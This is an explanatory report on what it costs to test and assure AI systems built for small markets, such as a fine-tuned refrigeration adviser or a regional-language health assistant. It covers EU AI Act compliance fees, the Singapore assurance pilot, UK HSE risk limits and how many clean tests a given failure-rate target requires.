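# Safety assurance for AI systems built for small markets

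## What small-market AI systems are and how they are tested

A small-market AI system has so few users or sales that a fixed testing cost is large for each one. It may serve a single firm, a small industry or the speakers of a regional language. Today, an organisation usually builds such a system by adapting a general model, which is a large language model that another company, such as OpenAI, Google or Meta, has trained on broad data for no particular purpose. Somebody has to show that the adapted system is safe enough to use, and much of that work costs the same whether ten people or ten million will rely on it. Regulators have faced the same problem with medicines for rare diseases, medical devices made in small numbers and light aircraft.

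### From a general model to a niche product

A developer can adapt a general model in several ways and often combines them. The simplest is prompting, which means writing standing instructions that the model receives with every question. A developer can also connect documents, such as manuals or leaflets. Software then searches them for passages relevant to the question and adds those passages to the model's input, so the model can use text that was not in its training data. A developer can go further and connect tools. The model then issues commands, a surrounding program carries them out and returns the results, and the model chooses the next step. An AI system that takes actions in this way over several steps is called an agent.

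Fine-tuning is further training on data for a particular task or field. It changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, cite research that put its typical cost below 1% of the original training cost. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) notes that small open models are fairly easy to fine-tune on consumer hardware. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety behaviour.

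Adapting a general model with prompts or documents doesn't change its weights, so earlier tests of the model still describe part of the product. Fine-tuning does change the weights, so those results are at best a guide to how the fine-tuned model will behave.

Most teams seem not to fine-tune their models. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams that were running or piloting agents between April and November 2025. Fourteen used off-the-shelf models without further training. Five fine-tuned on examples, and three of those did so only for clients whose data and budget justified it. The teams complained that a fine-tuned model needs costly retraining whenever the underlying model changes. Changing models can cause problems even without fine-tuning, and some teams kept old models running because a newer one broke their agent. Hospitals may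 be similar. About half of the US hospitals that used AI in 2025 described some of it as self-developed, and Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, think this mostly means commercial models that the hospital has modified, for instance by prompting.

### Who can see and test what

The upstream developer is the organisation that trains the general model, and the downstream developer is the one that fine-tunes, extends or builds on it. Each has about half of what a tester would want.

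The upstream developer has the training data, the records of safety training and the staff to run large general tests. It does not know that someone will ask its model how to drain oil from an ammonia compressor. Williams and colleagues doubt that any upstream developer could foresee the risks of every modification. The downstream developer knows the task and can talk to the customers, but knows only part of how the model came to behave as it does.

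How much the downstream developer can do about this depends on its access to the model. If the model stays on the upstream developer's servers, the downstream developer can do little more than send inputs and read outputs. With an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, the downstream developer can keep one version fixed, inspect the internals and run as many tests as its computers allow. But the upstream developer then sees less of what happens to the model and has less control over it.

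The original developer mostly gives the downstream developer documentation, in the form of a model card, a page that describes a model's abilities, limits and risks. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main public library of such models, as of January 2026. All but two had a card, and 376 had fields specific to safety. But the safety text often gave only general warnings that the model might produce harmful content, and did not describe a test procedure, list observed failures or explain when safety degrades. A downstream developer cannot use such warnings as evidence about its own product. Choosing a popular model does not help either, because download counts were practically unrelated to how thorough the cards were.

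The buyer often sees less of the system than either developer. Finance specialists who contributed to *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (2026) thought smaller institutions are less able to customise AI themselves and so may rely more on vendors. These specialists came from large organisations, so theirs is an outside view of small ones.

### Assurance and the assurance case

Assurance is the work of producing and checking evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, uses the word for the tools and techniques that "measure, evaluate, and communicate the trustworthiness of AI systems". The stated use matters because the same model may be safe enough to draft a dairy's emails but far from safe enough to tell a technician which valve to close.

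An assurance case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts with a main claim, for example that trained technicians can safely consult a particular AI adviser about ammonia plant. That claim depends on others: that the test questions resemble those technicians really ask, that dangerous answers were rare enough in the tests, and that the version on sale is the one the developer tested. Each of these claims needs its own evidence. Critics can then identify which claim fails more easily than they could from test results alone.

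Much of this cost is fixed, meaning it stays the same however many people use the system. An expert who writes 500 test questions charges the same fee whether the product has 60 customers or 60,000. Developers amortize a fixed cost by recovering it across many users or sales, but a small-market system has few of either.

### Three invented systems

Three examples run through everything that follows. All three are invented, and so are their figures.

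| Invented system | How its developer adapted a general model | Users | Use per year | Example of a harmful failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refrigeration adviser | Fine-tuning | Technicians at 60 small dairies | 12,000 questions | It advises opening a pipe that still holds ammonia, a toxic gas |
| Health-information assistant | Prompting and connected health documents | 5,000 people, in a language with 200,000 speakers | 50,000 conversations | It gives the wrong dose of a medicine |
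| Customs agent | Prompting and connected tools | One 40-person freight firm | 3,000 declarations | It files a false value for a shipment |

These are modest volumes. Each dairy asks about four questions a week, and the freight firm files roughly twelve declarations per working day.

Suppose, for illustration, that one round of testing costs $60,000 and that each developer must recover it within a year. Testing the adviser then costs $1,000 per dairy, or $5 per question. For the health assistant, it costs $12 per user, or $1.20 per conversation. The freight firm pays the full $60,000 alone, or $20 per declaration. A general assistant with ten million users would recover the same sum at 0.6 cents per user. Spreading the cost over several years would lower all of these figures, but only if the results stay valid that long, and a change of underlying model can invalidate them immediately.

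### Do niche systems get less testing?

The arithmetic suggests that they should. There is little direct evidence, and none of the surveys below sorts AI systems by market size, so they address the question only indirectly.

The largest body of data comes from US hospitals. Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and four colleagues analysed answers from 2,425 acute-care hospitals to a 2023 American Hospital Association survey, and published the results in *Health Affairs* in January 2025. *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) summarises them. About 65% of the hospitals used predictive models, which estimate such things as a patient's risk of getting worse. Of those hospitals, 61% had evaluated their models for accuracy and 44% for bias, meaning whether a model works less well for some groups of patients. They ran these evaluations on data from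 their own health systems, which matters here because a model trained on one population can misjudge another.

Hospitals were more likely to report local evaluation if they had higher margins, belonged to a multi-hospital system, or had built their own models, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Nong's team thought hospitals that built their own models likely evaluated them more because building and checking a model take similar expertise.

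Nong's figures, including the 61%, probably leave out hospitals that had checked only some of their models. Nong's team wrote that more than a third of hospitals did not provide assurance of accuracy, in a passage quoted in a trade-press account, Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* (2025). But *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a US government brief by Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), splits the answers to the same survey more finely. In 2023, 63% of hospitals with predictive models had checked all or most of them for accuracy, and another 17% had checked some or a few. For bias, the shares were 44% and 29%. Nong's figures are very close to the "all or most" shares.

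The government brief's newer figures show that by 2024, 71% of hospitals checked all or most of their models for accuracy and 57% checked them for bias. Both shares had risen, but independent hospitals changed little, going from 44% to 41% on accuracy and from 30% to 31% on bias. Members of multi-hospital systems went from 66% to 76% and from 46% to 62%. Size mattered much less than membership, with 65% of hospitals with under 100 beds checking accuracy, against 74% of those with 400 or more. A fixed cost of testing would produce this pattern, because small hospitals in a system can share a testing team. Another possible explanation is that independent hospitals buy from different suppliers, since 80% of customers of the leading supplier of hospital record software checked accuracy, against 52% of other hospitals.

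These figures call for caution. Only about half the hospitals responded in 2024, and only 37% of the 460 independent ones in the sample used predictive AI, which leaves roughly 170, too few for a three-point fall to be meaningful. Many respondents did not know whether their hospital had checked its models for accuracy (15%) or bias (21%). Apart from these, only about 3% and 5% of hospitals, respectively, said they had checked no models. The survey therefore partly measures whether the person filling in the form knew what colleagues had done. A hospital is also a small buyer rather than a small market, since the model it runs may serve hundreds of other hospitals and the vendor may have tested it well elsewhere. Richwine and colleagues cover the adoption of generative AI, which 77% of hospitals used by 2025, but not its testing.

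Evidence about small sellers is scarcer. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu et al., 2026) surveyed 27 companies with AI products, all affiliated with one start-up accelerator, between December 2025 and January 2026. Seven had no explicit criteria for judging their product. Nine relied on a small set of model answers that someone inspected by hand, and three had structured test sets with automated evaluation. At 19 companies, developers did the testing as a side task. Seventeen had low confidence that an update had improved their product. The sample is small and includes no large companies for comparison, and 23 of the 50 firms invited did not answer.

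Public model libraries also show what developers write down about safety, though not what they do. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) collected 2,688 public adaptations of four small general models. After a keyword filter, a language model read the remaining model cards and found 147, or 5.5% of the whole collection, that documented any safety intent or measures. Many of the adaptations are presumably experiments that no customer will use. The count of 147 may also be too high, because the paper's shortlist credits a model with a safety note when the note is about removing its refusals. Across Hugging Face more broadly, *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) counted 64,116 model cards with a section on risk, and about 85% of those sections had no substantive risk information.

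Some firms may not know which tests to ask for. In the survey of 1,347 UK business leaders that DSIT published, 94% were familiar with performance testing, 62% with bias audits and only 35% with red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. These figures don't show how many had paid for any of these tests.

How an AI system is tested may depend more on how unusual its task is than on the size of the firm. The 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed ranged from start-ups to global enterprises, and 15 of them had no benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test tasks with known right answers. They relied on user feedback, monitoring and trying two versions side by side. In the accompanying survey, 74% of the 31 deployed systems with data on this question relied on people to check the output. The sample leans towards the researchers' own contacts, and they warn against treating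 such figures as prevalence estimates. One team considered a standard benchmark infeasible because every customer had its own tools and local dialogue. Others worked in regulated fields with no public test data, and spent months collecting and labelling their own. The other five teams built benchmarks, but these were hard to reuse for any other deployment.

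## What assurance costs and who can carry the cost

When a benchmark fits only one deployment, that deployment has to pay for all of it. A short formula shows how much this matters:

cost per user = F/N + v

F is the fixed cost of assurance, N is the number of users, and v is the cost per user that grows with use. All three must cover the same period, such as a year. A larger market lowers F/N but does not change v.

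Most of the work before launch belongs in F. Somebody has to decide which failures matter, write test questions, pay experts to settle the right answers and write the assurance case. If a model judge (a language model that grades another system's outputs) does the grading, somebody must first compare its grades with an expert's. Most of the work in v comes after launch and includes checking outputs before anyone acts on them, running a judge on live traffic and investigating complaints.

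Some costs recur but do not grow with use. *AI Assurance* (2026), a testing strategy for company AI systems, lists maintaining test data as a running cost of evaluation. Revising the test questions after the model changes takes as long for 40 users as for 4 million, so the cost belongs in F. A developer whose supplier replaces the model twice a year may pay much of F twice a year.

Suppose that assuring a system takes 75 hours at an assumed $150 an hour, or $11,250. That is about $281 for each of the invented freight firm's 40 users, but under a cent each for 4 million users. Suppose also that a clerk paid $50 an hour spends ten minutes checking one customs declaration in 20. The firm files 75 declarations a year per employee, so checking adds about $31 per employee, and would add the same amount per user with 4 million users. The fixed cost, F, is therefore the freight firm's main problem,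 but it would hardly matter to a mass-market developer, whose cost per user would be almost entirely the variable cost, v.

Even a very large F adds little to the cost per user if the market is large enough. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) roughly estimates, with "very high uncertainty", that the most basic outside audit of a leading AI company would cost $300,000 to $600,000. The higher figure works out to 0.6 cents per person across 100 million users, but $15,000 per person across the freight firm's staff.

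### What testing took in Singapore

The figure of 75 hours is the middle of a range from Singapore, one of the few places that have published how much work such testing takes. In February 2025 the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot. It paired 17 organisations that had generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. About half of the 33 organisations were based in Singapore, and the rest came from eight other jurisdictions.

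An outside firm had to test each application as a whole, not just the model inside it. Nine of the applications were in full production, seven were available to a limited group of users, and one was still in testing. Twelve served the organisation's own staff, and twelve had a person in the loop.

Each organisation named the risks that worried it most. The most common was inaccurate or incomplete output, followed by unsafe content and breaches of rules specific to the use. Ready-made benchmarks were rarely useful except for general risks such as unsafe content. Testers more often wrote test data for each application, simulated unusual situations or tried to make the system misbehave. Human reviewers and model judges were each used in at least 13 of the 17 cases.

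Most testers used a few hundred test cases, though two used tens or hundreds of thousands. Many of the exercises took the organisation's team and the tester's a combined 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks, and a few took hundreds of hours. Computing and model fees do not appear to have been significant, although participants reported them inconsistently. Thirteen of the 17 had trouble finding or generating suitable test data, the most common difficulty. Five had problems with confidentiality or security, and four had trouble getting enough of their experts' time.

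At $150 an hour, 50 to 100 hours costs between $7,500 and $15,000, which a small developer might be able to afford. But this is probably a low estimate. Deciding what to test left little time for running the tests, so the test sets were small more because time was short than because anyone judged a few hundred cases to be enough. One contributor to the pilot's report estimated that catching a one-in-10,000 failure would take about 10,000 prompts for each kind of risk, and argued for more targeted methods because brute-force testing on that scale is unworkable. The organisers also chose not to see the test results, so the report has no count of the faults found in those hours.

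The participants were not mainly small firms either. They included Standard Chartered, the drug company MSD and Changi Airport. A large organisation can still own a small-market system, and Changi General Hospital's tool for summarising medical reports comes close to one. The hospital could supply a designated doctor and past patient records, but someone still had to add new annotations to the records before automated tests could use them. A 40-person freight firm may have only one employee who knows customs values well enough to annotate its records, and that employee also has to file declarations.

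### What an outside assessor charges

A developer may also have to pay someone to check its evidence. In the EU, this may be a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to carry out conformity assessments, which check that a product meets legal requirements before it is sold. BSI's *Fees for Conformity Assessment* (2025) lists what the certification company intends to charge for these assessments under the AI Act, the EU law that places extra duties on "high-risk" AI systems. BSI was not yet a notified body for AI when it published the list in October 2025.

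The table below applies the list to a firm with one site and one product. The two-day audit is an assumption, because BSI sets the length case by case.

| Item | BSI's rate | Quantity | First-year cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | €6,535 | 1 | €6,535 |
| Annual management, lowest tier | €2,720 | 1 | €2,720 |
| Audit of the quality management system | €2,390 a day | 2 days (assumed) | €4,780 |
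| Review of technical documents, data and models | €4,356 a day | 3 days (the minimum) | €13,068 |
| Total | | | €27,103 |
| Total after the 20% discount for a micro-enterprise | | | €21,682 |

Sixty dairies would each pay €361 towards the discounted bill. A company with a million customers would pay full price, which is less than 3 cents per customer. BSI gives small firms 15% off and medium ones 10%, but discounts of this kind cannot make up for such a large difference in the number of customers. The discounts also depend on the size of the company, not its market, so a large company with a product for one hospital gets no discount, while a tiny company with a million users gets the full 20%.

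These fees pay only for a review, so the developer must still produce the evidence. But many small-market developers may never need an outside assessor. In its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, the European Commission expected to require one only for remote biometric identification in public places and for AI safety components in products that already undergo outside assessment. Developers of other high-risk systems would do internal checks. The Commission estimated the cost of a notified body's review of one product at €3,000 to €7,500. BSI's minimum fee is well above that, even after the micro-enterprise discount.

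### Why the EU's cost estimates differ

Published estimates of what the AI Act will cost a company range from about €6,000 to €400,000 per system. Most come from one source, the European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, which the Brussels research institute CEPS and two consultancies carried out in late 2020. The study assumed that an average AI system costs €170,000 to develop. It listed the tasks that five legal requirements would create, gave each a standard number of minutes and priced the time at €32 an hour. The tasks came to 343 hours, or €10,977. Extra staff, security testing and data brought the total to €29,277 a year, about 17% of the development cost.

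The Commission's impact assessment used the same figures but arrived at a maximum of about €10,000. It left out €10,733 for robustness and accuracy, because a firm following standard practice would already check that its product works. It also left out €7,764 for human oversight, because the user would pay for it. It then removed about a third of the remainder for other work that firms would do even without a law, leaving €6,000 to €7,000.

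That method is reasonable for estimating the cost a law adds, but it leaves out much of the cost of assurance. The robustness and accuracy item is the testing itself, and the *AlphaEval* survey found that not every firm follows standard practice.

The largest cost estimates include a quality management system, the written procedures by which a firm controls its own work. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) gives the study's estimate as €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a new system, plus €71,400 a year to maintain it. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, had published a total of up to €400,000 for a small business, probably by adding the maintenance cost to the highest setup cost. CEPS objected that a firm pays this only if it has no such system already, and that later products cost less. Commission staff left the cost out because, according to ITIF's *The Fight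 to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), they thought most companies making AI systems already had a quality management system. A small software firm selling its first regulated product may well not have one.

| Estimate | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| €29,277 a year | All five requirements, for a firm that previously did none of the work | European Commission, support study |
| About €10,000 | Data, documentation and information for users only | European Commission, impact assessment |
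| €6,000–7,000 | The same, less work that firms would do anyway | European Commission, impact assessment |
| €16,800–23,000 | Outside conformity assessment, including the developer's paperwork | European Commission, support study |
| €193,000–330,000, then €71,400 a year | A new quality management system | CEPS |

The estimated cost also depends on the method of calculation. In *The AI Act*, Pellegrino, Mancini and colleagues calculated it in three ways for a modelled firm with 150 employees and €23.2 million in revenue. Applying the study's method to the firm's revenue gave €3.98 million, because dividing that revenue by €170,000 treats the firm as if it had more than 130 separate AI systems. Basing the calculation on research and development spending gave €610,947, and adding up the software and tasks the firm would need gave €301,200.

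All these figures depend on weak assumptions. Most of the experts at the study's workshop thought €32 an hour was too low for AI specialists. At €100 an hour, the same 343 hours would cost about €34,300, and the yearly total would rise from €29,277 to about €52,600. The experts also doubted the study's €10,000 allowance for testing during conformity assessment, because no common procedures for testing AI existed.

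There is little newer evidence. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) reports a survey of 44 companies that had begun to comply early, almost half of them with more than 750 employees. From their answers it estimates that costs would be 34% higher without harmonised standards, which are agreed technical specifications for how to comply. But 40% of respondents gave no figure. The estimate seems to count them as expecting no increase, because doing so and using the midpoint of each answer band (80% for the open-ended top band) gives an average of exactly 34%. Leaving them out gives about 57%.

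*Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, notes that the Commission now accepts that several costs could exceed its original estimates. The missing standards have begun to appear. In August 2026, EVS announced the first, on quality management, in *EN 18286 supporting compliance with the AI Act*.

A small developer with no quality system and no habit of testing should therefore treat €6,000 to €7,000 as far too low. The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* points out that even compliance totals do not show whether small firms suffer disproportionately or how much of the cost reaches consumers. The Commission's impact assessment says that developers of bespoke systems may be unable to spread fixed costs over more customers, because each customised system may need its own training data and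 tests.

### How much testing is worth paying for

A developer should keep testing as long as the next round avoids more expected loss than it costs. This loss is the chance that the round finds a fault, multiplied by the harm the fault would have caused undetected. If a round has a 2% chance of finding a fault in the refrigeration adviser that would have caused $2 million of harm, it avoids an expected loss of $40,000, provided the developer acts on the result.

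Later rounds usually find less, because the earlier ones have caught the common faults. The figures below are invented. The last column assumes that the developer bears 30% of any loss, through compensation and lost sales, and that technicians, dairies and their neighbours bear the rest.

| Round | Added cost | Expected loss avoided | Developer's share of that loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $10,000 | $40,000 | $12,000 |
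| Second | $10,000 | $20,000 | $6,000 |
| Third | $10,000 | $12,000 | $3,600 |
| Fourth | $10,000 | $6,000 | $1,800 |

The developer should stop after the third round if it counts everyone's losses, but it stops after the first if it counts only its own. The second and third rounds would have cost $20,000 and avoided $32,000 of expected loss, so skipping them leaves people $12,000 worse off overall. In general, a developer that bears a share s of the losses stops once s times the loss the next round would avoid is less than the cost of that round.

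Several things can make s small. A contract may limit the developer's liability, or the victim may be a passer-by who never bought anything. A firm with $200,000 in assets cannot pay $2 million in damages, even if it is fully liable. Customers often cannot tell a well-tested product from a badly tested one, which makes it hard for them to demand more testing. Reputation gives developers a reason to test more, and may work better in a tiny market, since 60 dairies would soon hear about an ammonia leak. If the freight firm builds its customs agent itself, it bears most of the fines and delays, so the amount of testing that serves its own interest is closer to the right amount.

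Under the rule, a product for a small market should get less testing than a popular one. A product with a hundredth of the users causes roughly a hundredth of the total harm, but a round of testing costs the same. Each of its users therefore faces a higher risk. Someone who finds that unfair can set a maximum risk per person and require enough testing to meet it, but some products for small markets will then be too expensive to sell.

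*AI Assurance* argues that repairing the damage from undetected failures costs far more than the evaluation that would have prevented them. This is plausible for a company with heavy traffic, but for a system that answers four questions a week at each dairy, whether it is true depends on how much damage one wrong answer can do.

### When the cost will not spread

A developer who cannot spread F over enough users can get somebody else to pay, make the evidence cheaper to produce, or gather less evidence.

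| Choice | Example for the refrigeration adviser | What happens to the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Charge each user more | Add $1,000 a year to each dairy's bill | It stays the same |
| Share the work | Write one set of questions with other firms serving ammonia plants | It stays the same only where products and uses are alike |
| Subsidise it | A public body or trade association pays the experts | It stays the same |
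| Make testing cheaper | AI drafts questions and grades routine answers | It stays the same only if experts check the drafts and grades |
| Restrict use | Refuse questions about opening pipes | The developer needs less, because the system can do less harm |
| Accept less evidence | Test 100 questions instead of 500 | It gets weaker, and users carry the added risk |
| Do not deploy | Technicians keep using manuals and the telephone | The developer needs none, but users lose the benefit |

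Charging more works when the product is valuable enough. Each dairy asks 200 questions a year. If every answer saves a technician ten minutes at $50 an hour, the dairy saves about $1,670, which covers $1,000 of testing but leaves only $670 to pay for the product itself. If every answer saved five minutes, the dairy would save less than the testing costs and would do better without the adviser.

Small firms could lower their costs by sharing facilities and procedures, though the evidence comes from cost models rather than firms' accounts. Pellegrino and colleagues estimated that EU-funded innovation hubs and test facilities would cut their modelled firm's costs by 24%, from €301,200 to €229,444. Participants in the Commission study's workshop suggested that small firms share the cost of quality management through common platforms. Procedures, such as a template for an assurance case, are easier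 to share than test results, because one firm's results are of little use to another that has fine-tuned a different model.

Some workshop participants also pointed to Singapore's practice of subsidising tests for small firms. The spending rule supports this when the developer bears only part of the losses. In the example above, a grant of $4,000 would make the second round worthwhile to the developer, and a grant of $6,400 would make the third worthwhile. Together, the grants would cost $10,400 and avoid $32,000 of expected loss. A subsidy is also easier to justify if the developer must publish the test questions for others to use.

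*AI Assurance* suggests ways to make testing cheaper, such as checking structured outputs with simple rules before paying for a model judge, and running the most expensive tests less often. For the customs agent, a rule could reject a declaration with a missing tariff code at almost no cost. But saving on judge fees will not help much if expert hours make up most of the bill.

Restricting use is often the most practical choice for a small developer. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for deploying AI agents, lists reduced scope among the proper responses to failed assurance, along with redesign, stronger controls and not deploying. But the restriction has to work, so if the adviser is only instructed not to discuss opening pipes, somebody must test whether technicians can get an answer by rewording the question. Software that limits the adviser to displaying pages from an approved manual needs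 much less testing.

Accepting less evidence can be sensible when little harm is possible, provided the developer tells buyers what it has not tested. Not deploying a system also has risks. Speakers of a regional language who lose a health assistant may turn to a general chatbot that nobody has tested in their language, or go without information.

### What AI has made cheaper

AI has probably cut the cost of writing one more test question to almost nothing. As of 2026, AI models can draft thousands of test questions, write the software that runs them and grade most of the answers. Testers in Singapore were already doing some of this in 2025. One used a language model to write representative questions from the document a road-safety chatbot was based on. Another used a model to turn Changi Airport staff's descriptions of typical travellers into large numbers of prompts.

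F has fallen by less, because writing questions was only part of it. The AI Verify Foundation found that human experts were involved in every stage of testing: choosing the risks, refining the measures, labelling data or supplying examples, checking the automated graders and interpreting the results. It also found that organisations underestimated how much expert time this would take. Few direct measurements of the saving exist, but an example shows why it is limited. Suppose that 30 of the 75 hours go on writing, running and grading tests, and 45 on work that needs an expert. If AI removes nine-tenths of the 30 hours, 48 hours remain, and the cost for each of 40 users falls from $281 to $180. Even if AI did all 30 hours of that work for free, each user would still pay $169, and the cost could fall further only if people trusted AI with the expert work as well.

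That trust is hard to establish when one model, or several closely related ones, writes the questions, answers them and grades the answers. If the model wrongly classifies a valve as safe to open, it may write no question about the valve, or mark the dangerous answer correct. A contributor from the accounting firm PwC warns of biased grading when the judge and the tested system share a model family, though PwC had not seen it in its own assessments. Having an expert independently grade a sample guards against this but takes more expert hours.

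Cheaper testing can also lead people to test more. *Frontier AI Auditing* predicts that automation will lower the cost of audits but says that auditors may need to spend the savings on more computing power as the stakes rise. A small developer might likewise be better off running 5,000 test questions at the old price than 500 at a lower one.

The cost of real data may be the hardest to remove. A model can generate technicians' questions, but the developer can't learn from it how often technicians at these 60 dairies ask about a particular old compressor, or what they call its parts. Records of real use would show this, but a new product has none, and older records may need anonymising and new labels. The refrigeration developer could instead spend a few days at the dairies writing down what technicians ask, but F must also include the cost of those days.

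## Setting a safety target and counting the tests it requires

The lower the failure rate a developer has to demonstrate, the more test questions, and so the more expert hours, it needs. The failure rate is the probability that one use of the system ends in a defined harmful failure, such as the refrigeration adviser telling a technician to open a pipe that still holds ammonia. A safety target is the highest failure rate, or the most total harm, that whoever is responsible will accept. A developer can limit the total harm its product causes or the risk to each user, and in a small market the choice greatly affects how much testing is needed.

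### Total harm or individual risk

A total-harm target caps the expected harm from all uses together. If people use a system N times a year and the target allows k failures a year, the failure rate p can be at most k/N. If the target allows one dangerous answer a year, the adviser, which answers 12,000 questions a year, may fail once in 12,000 questions. A product that answers 12 million questions a year needs a failure rate a thousand times lower.

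An individual-risk target caps each person's annual risk of death from the system at R. If someone uses the system u times a year, it fails at a rate of p per use, and a share q of its failures are fatal, that person's annual risk of death is u × p × q. The failure rate p can therefore be at most R/(uq), regardless of how many other people use the system.

The best argument for a total-harm target, and so for testing popular products more, is that an hour of expert testing prevents more injuries when a product has more users. Such a target also keeps useful niche systems from becoming too expensive to sell.

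One argument for an individual-risk target is that a wrong dose does the same damage to a speaker of a regional language as to a speaker of English, and it is hard to justify exposing the first to a higher risk because few people share the language. Total-harm targets set for each product can also allow a lot of harm across many products. If a thousand niche products each cause one serious injury a year, together they cause a thousand. A company could even loosen its own target by splitting a product into a hundred versions, each with a hundredth of the users and a hundred times the permitted failure rate.

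But an individual-risk target on its own can permit a lot of harm. Suppose one wrong dose in 1,000 from the health assistant is fatal, each user has ten conversations a year, and the cap is a 1 in 10,000 annual risk of death. The assistant could give a wrong dose in 1% of conversations and still meet the cap. Its 5,000 users would receive 500 wrong doses a year, and on average one user would die every two years. With 5 million users, there would be 500 deaths a year.

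### How Britain's safety regulator combines them

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), uses both ideas. Its *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) sets an upper limit on each person's risk. Below that limit, HSE weighs the cost of precautions against the harm they prevent. The limit is a 1 in 1,000 chance of death a year for workers, and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who bear a risk "in the wider interest of society". HSE treats any risk above these limits as unacceptable whatever the benefits, barring exceptional reasons. Below 1 in a million a year, it would not usually ask for further action. These figures are guidelines and cover only deaths. In June 2025 HSE was reviewing its guidance for inspectors but did not intend to change the framework's principles.

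Between the two levels, whoever creates the risk must keep reducing it until the next reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. This test comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains that a precaution can therefore be compulsory even when its costs exceed its benefits. No formula sets how far they can exceed them, though HSE accepts a larger disproportion when the initial risk is larger. In HSE's own extreme examples, £1 million is obviously too much to spend on sparing five staff bruised knees, but obviously not too much to spend on preventing an explosion that could kill 150 people.

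A small developer gets some relief under these rules because a precaution prevents fewer deaths in a small market. HSE does not take the firm's ability to pay into account. Suppose extra testing and repairs costing £40,000 a year would cut each technician's annual risk of death from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 4,000. With one technician at each of the 60 dairies, that prevents 0.015 deaths a year, worth £15,000 at the £1 million per death that HSE used in 2001. The cost is 2.7 times the benefit, and an inspector could argue for or against requiring it. With 6,000 technicians, the benefit would be £1.5 million, and the developer would plainly have to spend the money.

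HSE also expects standard precautions however briefly people are exposed. A machine needs its guard even if it runs for only a few minutes. The equivalent for a niche AI system would be a core set of basic tests, required however few users it has.

We assume that each technician asks 200 questions a year and that one dangerous answer in 100 is fatal, because technicians notice most of the others in time. The workers' limit then allows the adviser at most one dangerous answer in 2,000 questions. At that rate, all the dairies together would get six dangerous answers a year and have one death about every 17 years.

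This is a lenient target. Even in construction, only about 1 worker in 21,000 died at work in 1999/2000, and the adviser is just one of the hazards in an ammonia plant room. A developer could reasonably choose 1 in 10,000 instead, which would permit one failure in 20,000 questions. The limit should also hold for the heaviest user, since a technician who asks 1,000 questions a year runs five times the risk of one who asks 200.

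### How many clean tests a target needs

Call a test clean if the system gets through it without a harmful failure. If the true failure rate is p, one test is clean with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The developer wants enough tests that a system as bad as p would be unlikely to pass them all. If α is the chance of such a lucky pass that the developer will accept, then (1 − p)ⁿ must be no more than α, which gives

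n = ln(α)/ln(1 − p)

For 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and ln(α) is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so n is about 3/p. Conversely, if n tests produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

| Failure rate to rule out | Dangerous answers a year from the adviser | Clean tests for 95% confidence | Clean tests for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 120 | 299 | 459 |
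| 0.1% | 12 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 1.2 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 12,000 | 1 | about 36,000 | about 55,000 |

Most testers in the Singapore pilot used a few hundred test cases. If the adviser passed 300 tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be near 1%, or about 120 dangerous answers a year. To show that the adviser will average fewer than one dangerous answer a year, the developer needs about 36,000 tests without a failure, which is three years' worth of real questions.

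The estimate of 10,000 prompts to catch a one-in-10,000 failure, in the AI Verify Foundation's report on the pilot, is therefore far too low. Safeer Mohiuddin of the testing firm Guardrails AI gave that number for 99.99% confidence, which takes about 92,000 prompts by the formula. Ten thousand would catch such a failure only 63% of the time. He probably divided one by the failure rate, which gives the number of prompts that produce one failure on average. The correct number strengthens his case against brute-force testing.

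A good system can also fail the test. If the adviser's true failure rate is 0.1%, a tenth of the 1% target, it still has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 300 tests. The developer can allow for this by planning a longer test that permits one failure. With one failure in n tests, the 95% upper bound is about 4.7/n, so 474 tests with one failure support the same claim as 300 with none. The developer has to choose the length in advance, because someone who keeps adding tests until the result meets the target will eventually pass a bad system.

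Repairing a fault changes the system and may introduce another fault. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, conclude that the only way to gain confidence in a repair seems to be a long run of the repaired software without failures. They also show how slowly repairs improve reliability. In test data from a command and control system, the common faults appeared first, so total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure while the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold.

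### Which target lets testing shrink with the market

Under a total-harm target of one failure a year, p is 1/N and the developer needs about 3N clean tests, so the number of tests grows in proportion to use. Under an individual-risk target, the developer needs about 3uq/R clean tests, regardless of the number of customers. The table shows both calculations for the adviser, assuming that an expert takes two minutes to grade an answer and so charges $5.

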